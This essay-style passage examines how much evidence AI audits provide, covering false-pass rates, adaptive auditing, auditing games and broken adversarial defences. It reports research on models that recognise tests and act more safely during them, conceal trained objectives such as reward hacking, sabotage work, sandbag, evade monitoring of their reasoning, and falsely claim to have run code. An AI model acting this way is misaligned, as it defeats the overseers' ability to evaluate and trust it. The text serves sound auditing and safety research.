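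The last factor is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the shop thinks there is a 70% chance that the chatbot is safe, which is odds of 7 to 3. Suppose also that safe chatbots pass the audit 98% of the time. If unsafe chatbots pass 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, and a pass raises the probability of safety from 70% to about 71%. If unsafe chatbots pass only 10% of the time, the ratio is 9.8, and a pass raises the probability to about 96%.

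We can therefore define a badge as a mark with a likelihood ratio close to 1. There is no natural cut-off, but on the conventional scale that van Dongen and colleagues reproduce, a ratio between 1 and 3 is only "anecdotal" evidence, and strong evidence starts at 10. The false-pass rate limits how high the ratio can go. If unsafe systems pass 95% of the time, the ratio can't exceed 1/0.95, or about 1.05, even if every safe system passes.

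A buyer can also start from how sure it wants to be and work out how strict the audit must be. A shop that is 70% sure a chatbot is safe and wants to be 95% sure needs an audit that unsafe chatbots pass at most 12% of the time. If the shop starts at 30%, perhaps because it has heard bad things about the firm, that rate has to be at most about 2%. Somebody would have to estimate these rates, for example by giving the auditor systems with known flaws and counting how many pass.

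A failed audit can be informative even when a passed one isn't. In the example with the 95% false-pass rate, a failure lowers the probability of safety from 70% to 48%, because unsafe systems fail two and a half times as often as safe ones. But a buyer benefits from this only if the firm has to publish its failures.

The same test can be good evidence that a chatbot doesn't leak often, but only a badge when the concern is rare leaks. Suppose a safe chatbot leaks once in 100,000 conversations. If an unsafe one leaks once in 100, then 300 clean conversations have a likelihood ratio of about 20 in favor of safety, which raises a shop's confidence that its chatbot is safe from 70% to 98%. If an unsafe one leaks once in 1,000, the ratio is only about 1.35, and the shop's confidence rises to just 76%.

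### Where Mayo and the Bayesians disagree

So far the two approaches are compatible, since both depend on how often an unsafe system passes. They also give nearly the same bound. A Bayesian who initially treats every leak rate between 0 and 100% as equally probable will be 95% confident, after 300 clean conversations, that the rate is below about 1%. But the approaches differ on whether, once the data are known, it still matters how the auditor collected them.

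Suppose two auditors each find three leaks in 300 conversations. One had planned to stop after 300 conversations, and the other had planned to stop at the third leak, which came in conversation 300. Both now claim that the chatbot leaks in less than 2% of conversations. By Mayo's standard, the claim has passed with a severity of 85% for the first auditor and 94% for the second, because severity depends on what other results each plan could have produced. A Bayesian would treat the evidence as identical, because the plan doesn't affect how much better one leak rate predicts the data than another. Van Dongen and colleagues accept this. They think severity belongs in the design of the test, when the tester should ask whether the test will probably produce strong evidence and whether it limits the risk of misleading evidence.

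The Bayesian answer seems more natural here, since it's hard to see why a shop should care what the second auditor would have done if the third leak had come earlier. Mayo's concern is more convincing when somebody selects the results. If a chatbot leaks in 1% of conversations, it has a 5% chance of getting through 300 without a leak. If the firm repeats the test ten times and publishes only the best run, the chance that at least one run is clean is about 40%. A Bayesian can handle this too, by treating the evidence as "the firm published a clean run" instead of "a run was clean", but both the Bayesian and Mayo have to know about the other nine runs.

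Mayo also objects that a likelihood ratio compares a claim with only one rival, which may be very weak. In an example from van Dongen and colleagues, a single white swan is decisive evidence for "90% of swans are white" if the only alternative is "all swans are black". The chatbot firm could likewise compare a leak rate of 1 in 100,000 with a leak rate of 1 in 10. The 300 clean conversations would then favour its claim by more than 50 trillion to one, which is correct but useless to a shop that worries about a rate of 1 in 1,000. Van Dongen and colleagues reply that a claim can only be tested against a rival, and that the tester should choose a sensible one. For an audit, a sensible choice is the lowest leak rate that the buyer would find unacceptable. The buyer should choose it, since the firm has an interest in choosing a higher one.

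Bayesians have also objected to one of Mayo's examples, in which a plant discharges water that should be at about 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 would be an emergency. The average of 100 measurements is 152, with a standard error of 1. The claim that the water is above 153 has a severity of only 16%, so Mayo says we lack good evidence for it. Van Dongen and colleagues point out that the severity would still be 16% if the normal temperature were 100 degrees, and in that case somebody should obviously sound the alarm. Mayo answers that the measurements would then refute the assumption that the water was at 100 degrees, and that what to do about a result is a separate question from what it is evidence for. Likewise, the shop may lack good evidence that a chatbot is unsafe and still be right not to install it.

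### Test conversations and real ones

The calculation for the 300 conversations is valid only if they were independent and resembled conversations with customers, and neither is guaranteed. If the auditor wrote ten questions and reworded each 30 times, the chatbot might handle all the versions of a question the same way. The 300 conversations would then provide only as much evidence as ten, and the upper bound on the leak rate would be 26% instead of 1%.

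The test may also leave out some kinds of conversation. Suppose 2% of customers write in Welsh and the auditor tested only in English. The chatbot might leak in every Welsh conversation without the auditor finding out. The bound for all conversations is then about 3%, or 300,000 leaks a day, and a million more tests in English couldn't bring it below 2%. Customers can also change after the audit, for instance if the shop expands to a new country. *WATCH*, a paper on monitoring AI systems in use, argues that high-stakes deployments need continual monitoring as well as proof of reliability beforehand.

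The assumption that later conversations will resemble the tested ones is even less realistic when someone is attacking the chatbot. If a certain sentence always gets the chatbot to reveal an address, but ordinary customers type it once in a billion conversations, a random sample will almost never include it. An attacker who discovers the sentence can use it every time and share it with others. An attacker who has no such sentence can keep trying. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of working at least once in 3,000, by the same arithmetic the auditor used to decide how many conversations to hold.

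For this reason, the chatbot firm rewrote its claim to be about attackers instead of conversations. The firm claimed that at most 1 in 100 attackers would succeed, and it would withdraw the claim if two or more of 20 testers, working 40 hours each, got an address. That test is not very severe. If 1 in 10 attackers could get an address, there would still be a 39% chance that fewer than two testers succeeded. Even if none succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 14%. To support the claim of 1 in 100, the auditor would need about 300 testers, all unsuccessful, which would take 12,000 hours. The claim is falsifiable, but the firm can't afford to test it well, and it would be more honest to claim a rate of at most 14%.

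### Auditors who change their plans

Good auditors don't usually follow a fixed list of questions. If the chatbot hesitates when someone mentions a refund, the auditor will ask more about refunds, and may stop once the problem is clear. This is sensible, but the usual error rates no longer apply, because they assume that the auditor decided beforehand what to sample and when to stop. An auditor who runs the usual significance test after every question, and stops as soon as it shows a problem, will eventually report a problem in any system, whether or not it has one. A written plan helps only if the auditor follows it. Rubin (2025) argues that if a plan allows deviations in response to the data, those deviations raise the error rate by an unknown amount.

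*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* offers a remedy that treats the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the firm claims that its chatbot answers at least 90% of questions correctly in every kind of conversation that makes up at least 5% of its traffic. The auditor starts with $1 and bets against this claim, guessing that the chatbot has a weak spot where it is right only 70% of the time. Each correct answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.3/0.1, or 3.

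If the chatbot is right exactly 90% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to make money, and can expect to lose it if the chatbot does better. This holds whenever the auditor stops and whichever kind of conversation the auditor tries next, because the firm's claim covers every kind. A theorem called Ville's inequality then implies that, if the claim is true, the auditor has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. An auditor who reaches $20 can therefore reject the claim with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Four wrong answers in the first nine questions would be enough, since they turn $1 into about $23.

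An auditor who fails to reach $20 hasn't shown that the chatbot is good. To show that, the auditor tests a second claim, that their way of choosing questions will have found a weak spot by the end of a fixed budget, say 200 questions. The paper proves that no valid procedure has more than a very small chance of rejecting this claim early, because the auditor might still find the weak spot with the last few questions. Once the budget is used up, the auditor continues with a new $1 and reverses the bets, so that correct answers now make money. If this second stake reaches $20, the chatbot passes. If neither stake reaches $20, the audit is inconclusive.

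Even then, the chatbot has passed only this auditor's search. A pass supports the broader claim that there are no weak spots only if the auditor's method is sure to eventually find any that exist, and the budget is large enough. One experiment simulated a system that did worse on chemistry questions. Auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often missed the problem, so the system passed. The paper calls these passes mathematically correct but warns that people could misread them as evidence of robustness. Auditors who chose questions based on earlier answers did much better, and an auditor who already knew where the weak spot was could expose it with 15 to 25 questions.

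The researchers also tried the method on a real system that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given each question's category.

Sequential testing can require far fewer examples. González Lara, Dulce Rubio and colleagues (2025), in *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy*, tested systems meant to limit what their outputs reveal about any one person's data. They cut the number of examples needed to detect violations from 50,000 to a few hundred. But it is easier to detect a violation than to show that a rare failure is absent. With random sampling, supporting the claim that a leak rate is below 0.1% still takes about 3,000 conversations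 without a leak. And the experiments in *Adaptive auditing* looked only for weak spots that made up at least 5% of the inputs, so they don't show how well the method would detect a single dangerous sentence.

### Models that recognise a test

A chatbot might also behave differently because it is being tested. Suppose it leaks in 1% of real conversations, but recognises 90% of test conversations as tests and never leaks in those. Its leak rate in the audit is then 0.1%, so it gets through 300 test conversations without a leak 74% of the time instead of 5%.

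Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, looked for this kind of behaviour in language models. They define evaluation faking as any change in a model's behaviour when it recognises a test, whether as a strategy or as a side effect of training. In one experiment, they gave 17 models 313 harmful requests, disguised with a role-play trick, and measured how often the models responded safely. A separate language model checked the models' written reasoning for mentions of being evaluated.

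Without any hints, the models rarely mentioned it. The highest rate was 12%, for the reasoning model QwQ-32B. When the researchers told the models they were undergoing a formal safety evaluation, some became much more cautious. DeepSeek-V3's rate of safe responses rose from 55% to 100%, and Mistral Large's from 3% to 78%. A small model with 3 billion parameters stayed at 5%. The researchers found that larger models and reasoning models were generally more prone to the effect.

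A safety score can therefore depend heavily on whether a model has been told about the test, but real auditors wouldn't announce it. In a more realistic setup, the researchers gave some models a memory of previous interactions. Mistral Large responded safely 92% of the time when its memory contained records of earlier evaluations, and 15% of the time when it contained ordinary conversations. Recognising the test may not explain all of this difference. When the researchers added a false statement that no evaluation was taking place, the model mentioned an evaluation in only 6% of cases, down from 97%, yet it still responded safely 72% of the time. Perhaps it recognised the test without mentioning it, or perhaps the records themselves made it more cautious. With the same kind of memory, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mentioned an evaluation in 92% of cases but responded safely in only 7%,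 so a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better in it.

These models are old by now, and developers have since reported the problem in much more capable ones. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's safety testing, OpenAI says that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. According to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the card, GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without saying so. OpenAI also found the new model better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. Auditors who search that reasoning for signs that a model has recognised a test, as Fan and colleagues did, may therefore miss cases where the model recognises the test but doesn't mention it.

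The newsletter's author suspects that the model also underperformed on tests of dangerous biological knowledge, where some scores fell slightly. This is possible, but a small drop could have other causes, and one outside evaluator found large improvements in the same area.

### Failures too rare to appear

An auditor who only counts leaks needs about 3 million clean conversations to support a claim that a chatbot leaks in no more than one in a million. An auditor with access to the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word can instead estimate how likely a given prompt is to cause a leak, even if the model never actually leaks. The auditor can then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small sample to the riskiest prompt in a much larger one.

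For example, suppose the riskiest of 300 prompts has a leak probability of 1 in 100,000, and this maximum appears to grow tenfold whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. The riskiest of 3 million prompts should then leak about 10% of the time. But if the maximum grows only fivefold each time, the forecast is about 0.6%. Only a few of the 300 prompts are risky enough to help the tester decide between the two growth rates, so the forecast is very uncertain. The tester can at least check it on 30,000 prompts, where the maximum should be 1 in 1,000 with tenfold growth and 1 in 4,000 with fivefold growth.

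Extrapolation works only if the rare failures are extreme versions of something already visible in the sample. If the chatbot leaks only in response to one odd sentence, and no prompt in the sample resembles it, the tester may be unable to detect it from the leak probabilities of the sampled prompts. And if the chatbot recognises the prompts as a test, the tester will be extrapolating from its behaviour in tests, which may differ from its behaviour in ordinary use.

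## Experiments that test the auditors

An ordinary audit gives no estimate of its false-pass rate, because when a system passes, nobody knows whether the auditor missed a flaw. Researchers can test an auditor by planting a flaw in a system, hiding it from the auditor, and seeing whether the auditor finds it.

For example, someone could make 48 copies of the chatbot and train 24 of them to leak addresses, each in a different situation, such as when a customer mentions a bereavement. They would seal the list of leaky copies and give the auditor all 48 in random order. The share of leaky copies that the auditor passes estimates the false-pass rate, and the share of clean copies that the auditor fails estimates the false-alarm rate. The clean copies are necessary because, without them, an auditor who failed every copy would get a perfect score.

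Even a test with 24 flawed copies gives only a rough estimate of how often an auditor passes unsafe chatbots. The shop that wanted to go from 70% to 95% sure that its chatbot was safe needed an audit that unsafe chatbots pass at most 12% of the time. If the auditor catches all 24 copies, the 95% upper bound on its false-pass rate is just under 12%. If it misses one, the bound is about 18%.

### Searching for a hidden objective

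Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* and called it an auditing game. They trained a language model to pursue high scores from its graders instead of doing what the graders wanted (reward hacking), and to conceal this objective. Four teams with different levels of access then searched for the objective without knowing what it was. Three teams found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

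This shows that auditors can find an objective that a model has learned to conceal. But three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The same people can't repeat the audit to narrow this range, because they now know the answer.

In 2025, Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit from scratch as often as researchers like. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and look at its internal activity. It solved the Marks game in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early guesses, and pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may overstate the agent's ability, since the researchers had also used this game to develop it. Another agent, which held hundreds of conversations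 in parallel, found 7 of 10 other planted behaviours, although a person had to read its many transcripts.

Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the design on a much larger scale. They made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One version praised the work of Anthropic researchers and treated everybody else normally. Another made up citations when asked for sources on AI safety. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on conversations that showed the behaviour or on fictional documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other.

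The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
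| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| One of these three tools, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the agent gives the model raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, the model writes what the *user* might say. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer and the model finishes it. The helper model comes up with many varied inputs for these tools, which the agent was bad at doing alone. When the agent had text completion without a helper, it didn't use the tool in two thirds of the runs.

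The agent exposed the model that flattered Anthropic researchers through user sampling, which means asking a model to write users' messages. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent compared how it treated people from different companies. With user sampling and a helper, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An agent with only ordinary chat rarely identified it.

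Some tools made the agent worse at auditing. Honesty steering changes a model's internal activity to push it towards honest answers, but the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. Petri's results helped the agent with some behaviours and distracted it from others. With ordinary chat, the agent identified the model that cared strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but in only 37 when it also had Petri's results.

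Even with the best tool, the agent missed the behaviour in 42% of runs on average, and the rate varied widely between models. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, text completion with a helper succeeded 87% of the time. On models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, the average success rate across tools was 22%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. An auditor who had practised only on the easy models could accurately report a miss rate of 13% and then miss most of the flaws in the hard ones.

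Seth and Sankarapu said they would change their minds if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives without looking inside the model. These results fall short of that. A success rate of 58% is encouraging but too low to count as routine, and ten guesses per run is generous. A stronger agent might do better.

### Clean models and false alarms

All 56 models in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would accuse a clean model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on five models. Three had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and two were clean. An automated agent first produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher with a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were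 saboteurs.

The researcher classified all five models correctly. Guessing by coin toss would do this about 3% of the time, but the researcher also found specific acts of sabotage by each of the three saboteurs. The researcher put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of those three and below 50% for each clean model, though there were some warning signs in the clean models that a real audit would have followed up.

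Without the researcher, the audit would have missed two of the three saboteurs. The agent had correctly flagged individual transcripts, including some in which a model stated that it intended to commit sabotage. But the overall report obscured these flags because the agent averaged its scores and summarised thousands of transcripts.

The comparison was harder than it might have been in practice because the two clean models behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic releases. All three saboteurs would have stood out from a released model by their scores alone. But the comparison was also easier in one way, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide from auditors. The experiment is good evidence that Anthropic's audit can fail a model that sabotages openly, but it provides much less evidence about a careful one.

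Models sometimes confess to flaws that nobody planted. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) questioned a clean model, one with no planted behaviour, and counted how often it confessed to each of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench. It confessed to each of 12 behaviours in at most 1.5% of its answers. For the other two, promoting itself and making users emotionally attached to it, the rate reached 16.5%, compared with 97% and 100% for models that had learned those behaviours in training. When pressed to name a goal, the clean model often made one up, such as maximising user engagement. A confession under pressure is therefore weaker evidence of a planted flaw if clean models often make the same one.

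### A sealed test on stroke patients

The most complete count of both kinds of error comes from medicine. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients to build eight models. Four predict whether a patient will die within six months, and four predict whether a patient will be dead or dependent on others at six months. They made three flawed copies of each model, for a total of 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones.

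Each flawed copy had one of three kinds of flaw. Some underestimated the risk for a particular group, such as older patients with a certain symptom. Some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that drowsiness, for example, appeared to protect patients. In the rest, the predicted risk jumped at an arbitrary point, such as a certain blood pressure. Liu and Yang fixed the list of flaws and the rules for judging the results before the first audit.

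The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could enter the details of imaginary patients and see the model's predictions but not its internal workings. Before the test, Liu and Yang noticed that error messages from their software would have exposed the part that added the flaw, which could have made the auditor look more skilled than it was. They fixed this. After the test, they checked all the queries and found no attempt to look inside the audited models during the query-only audits.

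GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 24 models three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest reversed effect. Because the three runs on each model always agreed, they count as one result per model, or 23 out of 24, for which Liu and Yang give a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. The false-pass rate for flaws like these could therefore be from 1% to 20%.

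Liu and Yang had predicted that at most 10% of the reported problems would fail an automatic check against the model, but 60% of the 1,089 reports they could check failed. In a later analysis, they found that most of the failed reports described something real but small, such as a slight jump in risk at a certain age. About 15% of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang couldn't find in the model. The auditors listed an average of 17 problems for clean models, compared with 10 for flawed ones, and 21 of the 24 audits of clean models reported at least one problem.

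A hospital that rejected every model for which the auditor reported a problem would reject at least 69 of the 72 flawed cases, but also 21 of the 24 clean ones. If the hospital was 70% sure that a model was clean before the audit, it should still be about 67% sure after rejecting it. Nearly every system fails this audit, so the result is about as uninformative as that of an audit nearly every system passes.

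The same counts suggest that the hospital would do better to check only the first problem on the list and reject the model if that problem is real. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 72 audits of flawed models, so this rule would reject at least those 68 cases. It would also reject 6 of the 24 clean ones. Clean models would then pass at least 13 times as often as flawed ones, and a pass would raise the hospital's confidence from 70% to about 97%. But it is easy to find a good rule after seeing the results, and this one relies on only eight clean models, so it would need a new test.

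A simple script found all 24 flaws, and none of its reports failed the check. Liu and Yang point out that the comparison isn't fair, because the script's writers knew which three kinds of flaw to look for and built it around the measures used in the check. But GPT-6 Astra also had help, since its instructions asked for problems of exactly these three kinds, though they didn't mention planted flaws. It is unknown how well it would find a flaw of another kind.

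### Faults in the audit itself

An auditor can also miss a flaw because the auditing software is broken. Li and colleagues found several software faults in their own audit of safety benchmarks, in which they changed the questions and compared the answers. Rewording a question should make little difference, whereas changing its substance should often change the answer.

Suppose a question has three possible answers, labelled A, B and C. The auditor's program relabels them 1, 2 and 3, asks the model again, and gets the same answer. After 200 questions with no changed answers, the auditor concludes that the labels don't matter. But the program may have stored the new labels where the scoring code never reads them, so that the model received the original question twice.

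On two of Li and colleagues' five benchmarks, the relabelling changed none of the questions that the model was scored on. An earlier check had put the share of unchanged questions at 0.2% and 1.8%, because it covered a different part of the software, where the relabelling worked. Nobody could have noticed the error from the final numbers, since the results are the same whether the model ignores the labels or the program fails to change them.

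They describe four other kinds of failure:

- The program can misread the answers. In one case it understood only 44% of a model's replies and marked the rest as wrong, so rewording a question could change the score just by making the reply harder to read.
- The scoring can be wrong. A score of 99% on a test for stereotypes looked like excellent fairness, but it meant that the model almost always preferred the stereotyped sentence.
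- The error bars can be wrong, if the calculation ignores the fact that each changed question belongs with an original one.
- A correct number can have two opposite meanings. One model's answers didn't change at all when the researchers swapped the demographic groups in the questions, which could mean that the benchmark was broken or that the model was perfectly fair.

The researchers introduced one of the scoring errors while repairing the relabelling. The new code looked for two particular words among the model's 50 most likely next words. It usually found neither and returned a default answer, so the measured effect of rewording was exactly zero.

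An auditor can expose some of these faults by planting a flaw. For example, the auditor could run the program on a dummy model that always picks the answer labelled A, and check whether the program detects that the labels affect the answers. Li and colleagues considered planting faults in their software, but decided to record the ones they ran into instead, because people can plant only the faults they have already thought of.

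The six-point check is meant to catch such problems before anyone relies on the results. It tests whether (1) the changes reach the scored question and the program can read the answers, (2) the model does better than guessing, (3) the rewordings have enough effect to serve as a comparison, (4) the error bars are calculated with the pairs kept together, (5) the report explains what a fair model should do, and (6) someone has tested every repair.

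Of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, three were unsuitable for this kind of audit, three relied on scoring that nobody had validated, and two failed a numerical check. The remaining two passed every check in use, but Li and colleagues still classed them as exploratory because the last two of the six points were only proposals. Since no result could have counted as confirmatory, the lack of confirmatory results is no evidence about the benchmarks, just as a pass would be no evidence if nothing could fail. The list of faults is more useful, and Li and colleagues want every such audit to publish one and report how each fault affected the numbers.

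### How much access an auditor needs

A debate about auditors' access had begun before most of these experiments. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only enter inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words. White-box access lets the auditor examine the whole model, including its weights, and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and uses the system, such as training data, code and internal test results.

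Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits depend too much on which inputs the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place. And a black-box auditor can't examine the parts of a system separately. If the chatbot firm has a filter that blocks anything resembling an address, the auditor can't tell whether the model would leak addresses without it. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should always disclose their level of access, and that audits meant to be more rigorous need more access. Developers worry that white-box access would let someone steal the model, but an auditor can run any test on a model without being able to copy it.

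Some later experiments suggest that auditors need more than black-box access. Anthropic found that tools for looking inside the model and searching its training data were key to winning the auditing game in Marks et al. (2025). In the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) show that training a model further can help an auditor find behaviour that prompting misses. They made five models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. One, for instance, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. They also made five similar models that behaved well. Ten kinds of prompting attack, with 100 answers each, couldn't distinguish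 the two groups. The researchers then trained all ten models on examples of the bad behaviour, but let the training change only a small fraction of each model's parameters. The models that already had the behaviour began to show it much sooner than the others. An auditor can use this method without knowing what triggers the behaviour, but has to guess what the behaviour might be.

In AuditBench, by contrast, the three best tools were all black-box. Tools that used the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing. In one case, a tool that translates internal activity into recognisable concepts helped the agent find a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16, but the agent found it in 15 when it used prefilling with a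 helper.

Liu and Yang likewise found that GPT-6 Astra described two small neural networks about as accurately without their weights as with them. Neither network had planted flaws, so this doesn't show whether the weights would have helped it find any.

These results don't refute Casper and colleagues, because an auditor with white-box access can still run every black-box test. An agent that does worse with more tools is using them badly, and a better agent might not. "Black-box" covers different situations. For example, an auditor limited to the shop's chat window couldn't write the beginning of the chatbot's answer or make it continue raw text, which were among the most successful techniques. Readers can learn from the level of access in an audit report only what the auditor could have tried. To find out how much the auditor would have caught, someone has to plant flaws and test the auditor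 with that level of access.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than the flaws that systems actually have, so the detection rate for planted flaws may not apply to real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves clear traces in its internal activity, which may not be true of behaviour that develops gradually in ordinary training. The flaws in the stroke models were also large, and the auditor missed the smallest reversal.

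Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones, since researchers often train a model to hide them, which may not be true of natural flaws. Some planted flaws may be faint, and an auditor who finds nothing in a model that hardly shows its flaw may not have missed much. Kane and colleagues tested their method on seven of the smaller models that accompany AuditBench, chosen for how clearly they showed the planted behaviour.

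Researchers have responded by planting flaws in several ways, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, and by testing their methods on flaws that nobody planted. Kane and colleagues tested theirs on Qwen3.6, which sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. When they let training change 5% of the adjustable parameters, Qwen reached 64% of the level of fabrication it reached when training could change all of them. For two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in Qwen, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, that percentage was zero.

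This is encouraging, but Kane and colleagues could test for the false claims only because other researchers had already found them. Known natural flaws are probably easier to find than unknown ones. Kane and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

People also search differently when they know there is something to find. The agents in AuditBench had instructions to identify a planted behaviour, so they had no reason to stop early and declare the model clean. An auditor who has just passed 49 chatbots in a row may spend only an afternoon on the fiftieth. Treutlein and colleagues reduced this problem by including clean models. Liu and Yang reduced it by not mentioning planted flaws in the instructions and saying that the list of problems could be empty. A certifier could go further and send a few flawed chatbots through its normal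 queue under the names of invented firms. The auditors would treat them like any other application, and the certifier would learn its false-pass rate under working conditions, at least for the flaws it planted.

The hardest flaws to test for are those that a capable model would hide deliberately. Treutlein and colleagues want to try saboteurs that have learned to conceal their aims or that recognise an audit and behave well during it. They also suggest saboteurs that do slightly worse work than they could, in ways that look like honest mistakes. No single transcript would reveal this kind of sabotage, so an auditor would have to compare the model's average performance over many tasks with what it should be able to achieve. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated agents do this effectively.

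## Robustness claims under independent attack

Planted flaws may not resemble the flaws in real systems. Published defences let us test audits without this problem. A research team proposes a method for protecting an AI system, tests it, and reports that it works. Other researchers then try to break it. The team's own test is like an audit that the system passed, and the later attack shows whether it should have passed.

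Most of the early defences dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a model get them wrong. The change can be so small that a photograph of a cat looks the same to a person, but an image classifier labels it a lorry.

### Thirty-two defences

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and evaded all of them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted papers that claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the model, except two that offered mathematical proofs. The attacks stayed within the limits each paper had set and defeated six of the nine defences completely and one partly. Accuracy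 under attack fell to zero for four of the defences when they were tested on their own.

All seven defenses had the same weakness. They made adversarial examples harder for standard attack methods to find, but did not eliminate them. The original tests had come out clean because they failed to detect these examples.

One defence that held up was Madry and colleagues' method of training a classifier to label adversarial examples correctly. Their classifier labelled only 47% of images correctly under attack, but Athalye and colleagues found nothing that contradicted the paper, because it hadn't claimed that attacks would always fail.

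The obvious remedy was for inventors to test their own defences before publishing with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. Almost nobody did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly everybody did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether this had helped by attacking thirteen defences from three leading conferences. They defeated all thirteen, although almost all of the papers included an adaptive evaluation. They used only well-known tools, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the inventors had tried. They told the inventors before publishing, and every team agreed that the attacks worked except one, which didn't reply.

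Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences that illustrated different ideas, so these aren't a random sample. But the team chose them before knowing the results and reported on all of them. If we treat the thirteen as a random sample anyway, the 95% lower bound on the share of such robustness claims that would fail under independent attack is 79%.

The thirteen cases show that in 2020 a defence's passing its inventors' tests was very weak evidence of robustness, even after peer review. They don't establish the false-pass rate, because an unknown number of broken defences failed those tests and never became papers. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the underlying ideas may well improve robustness when somebody builds and tests them better.

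Defences for language models have done no better. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues got past twelve recent ones, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve.

### Rules that make a claim refutable

Several of the researchers who had been breaking defences also wrote guidance on testing them. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that without a threat model, the claim that a defence works is often either unfalsifiable or trivial to refute. If nobody has specified how much an attacker may change a photograph, a critic can claim to refute the defence by replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a lorry, and the defence's inventor can dismiss any other attack as unrealistic.

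An attack refutes a robustness claim only if it stays within the claim's threat model. If the inventor of a defence claims robustness to changes up to a certain size, a critic who defeats it by rotating the picture has learned something useful about the defence but hasn't refuted the claim. The inventor, in turn, must assume that attackers know how the defence works. Cryptographers have followed this rule since the nineteenth century, keeping a key secret and assuming that the enemy knows everything else. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to have such secrets if the owner can easily replace them and nobody can work them out by querying the system.

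Adaptive evaluation is necessary because researchers have tuned existing attacks against existing defences, so a new defence may stop those attacks by accident. After finishing a defence, its inventor therefore has to try as hard as possible to break it. Random testing is not a substitute because it will usually miss a rare failure that an attacker could target directly.

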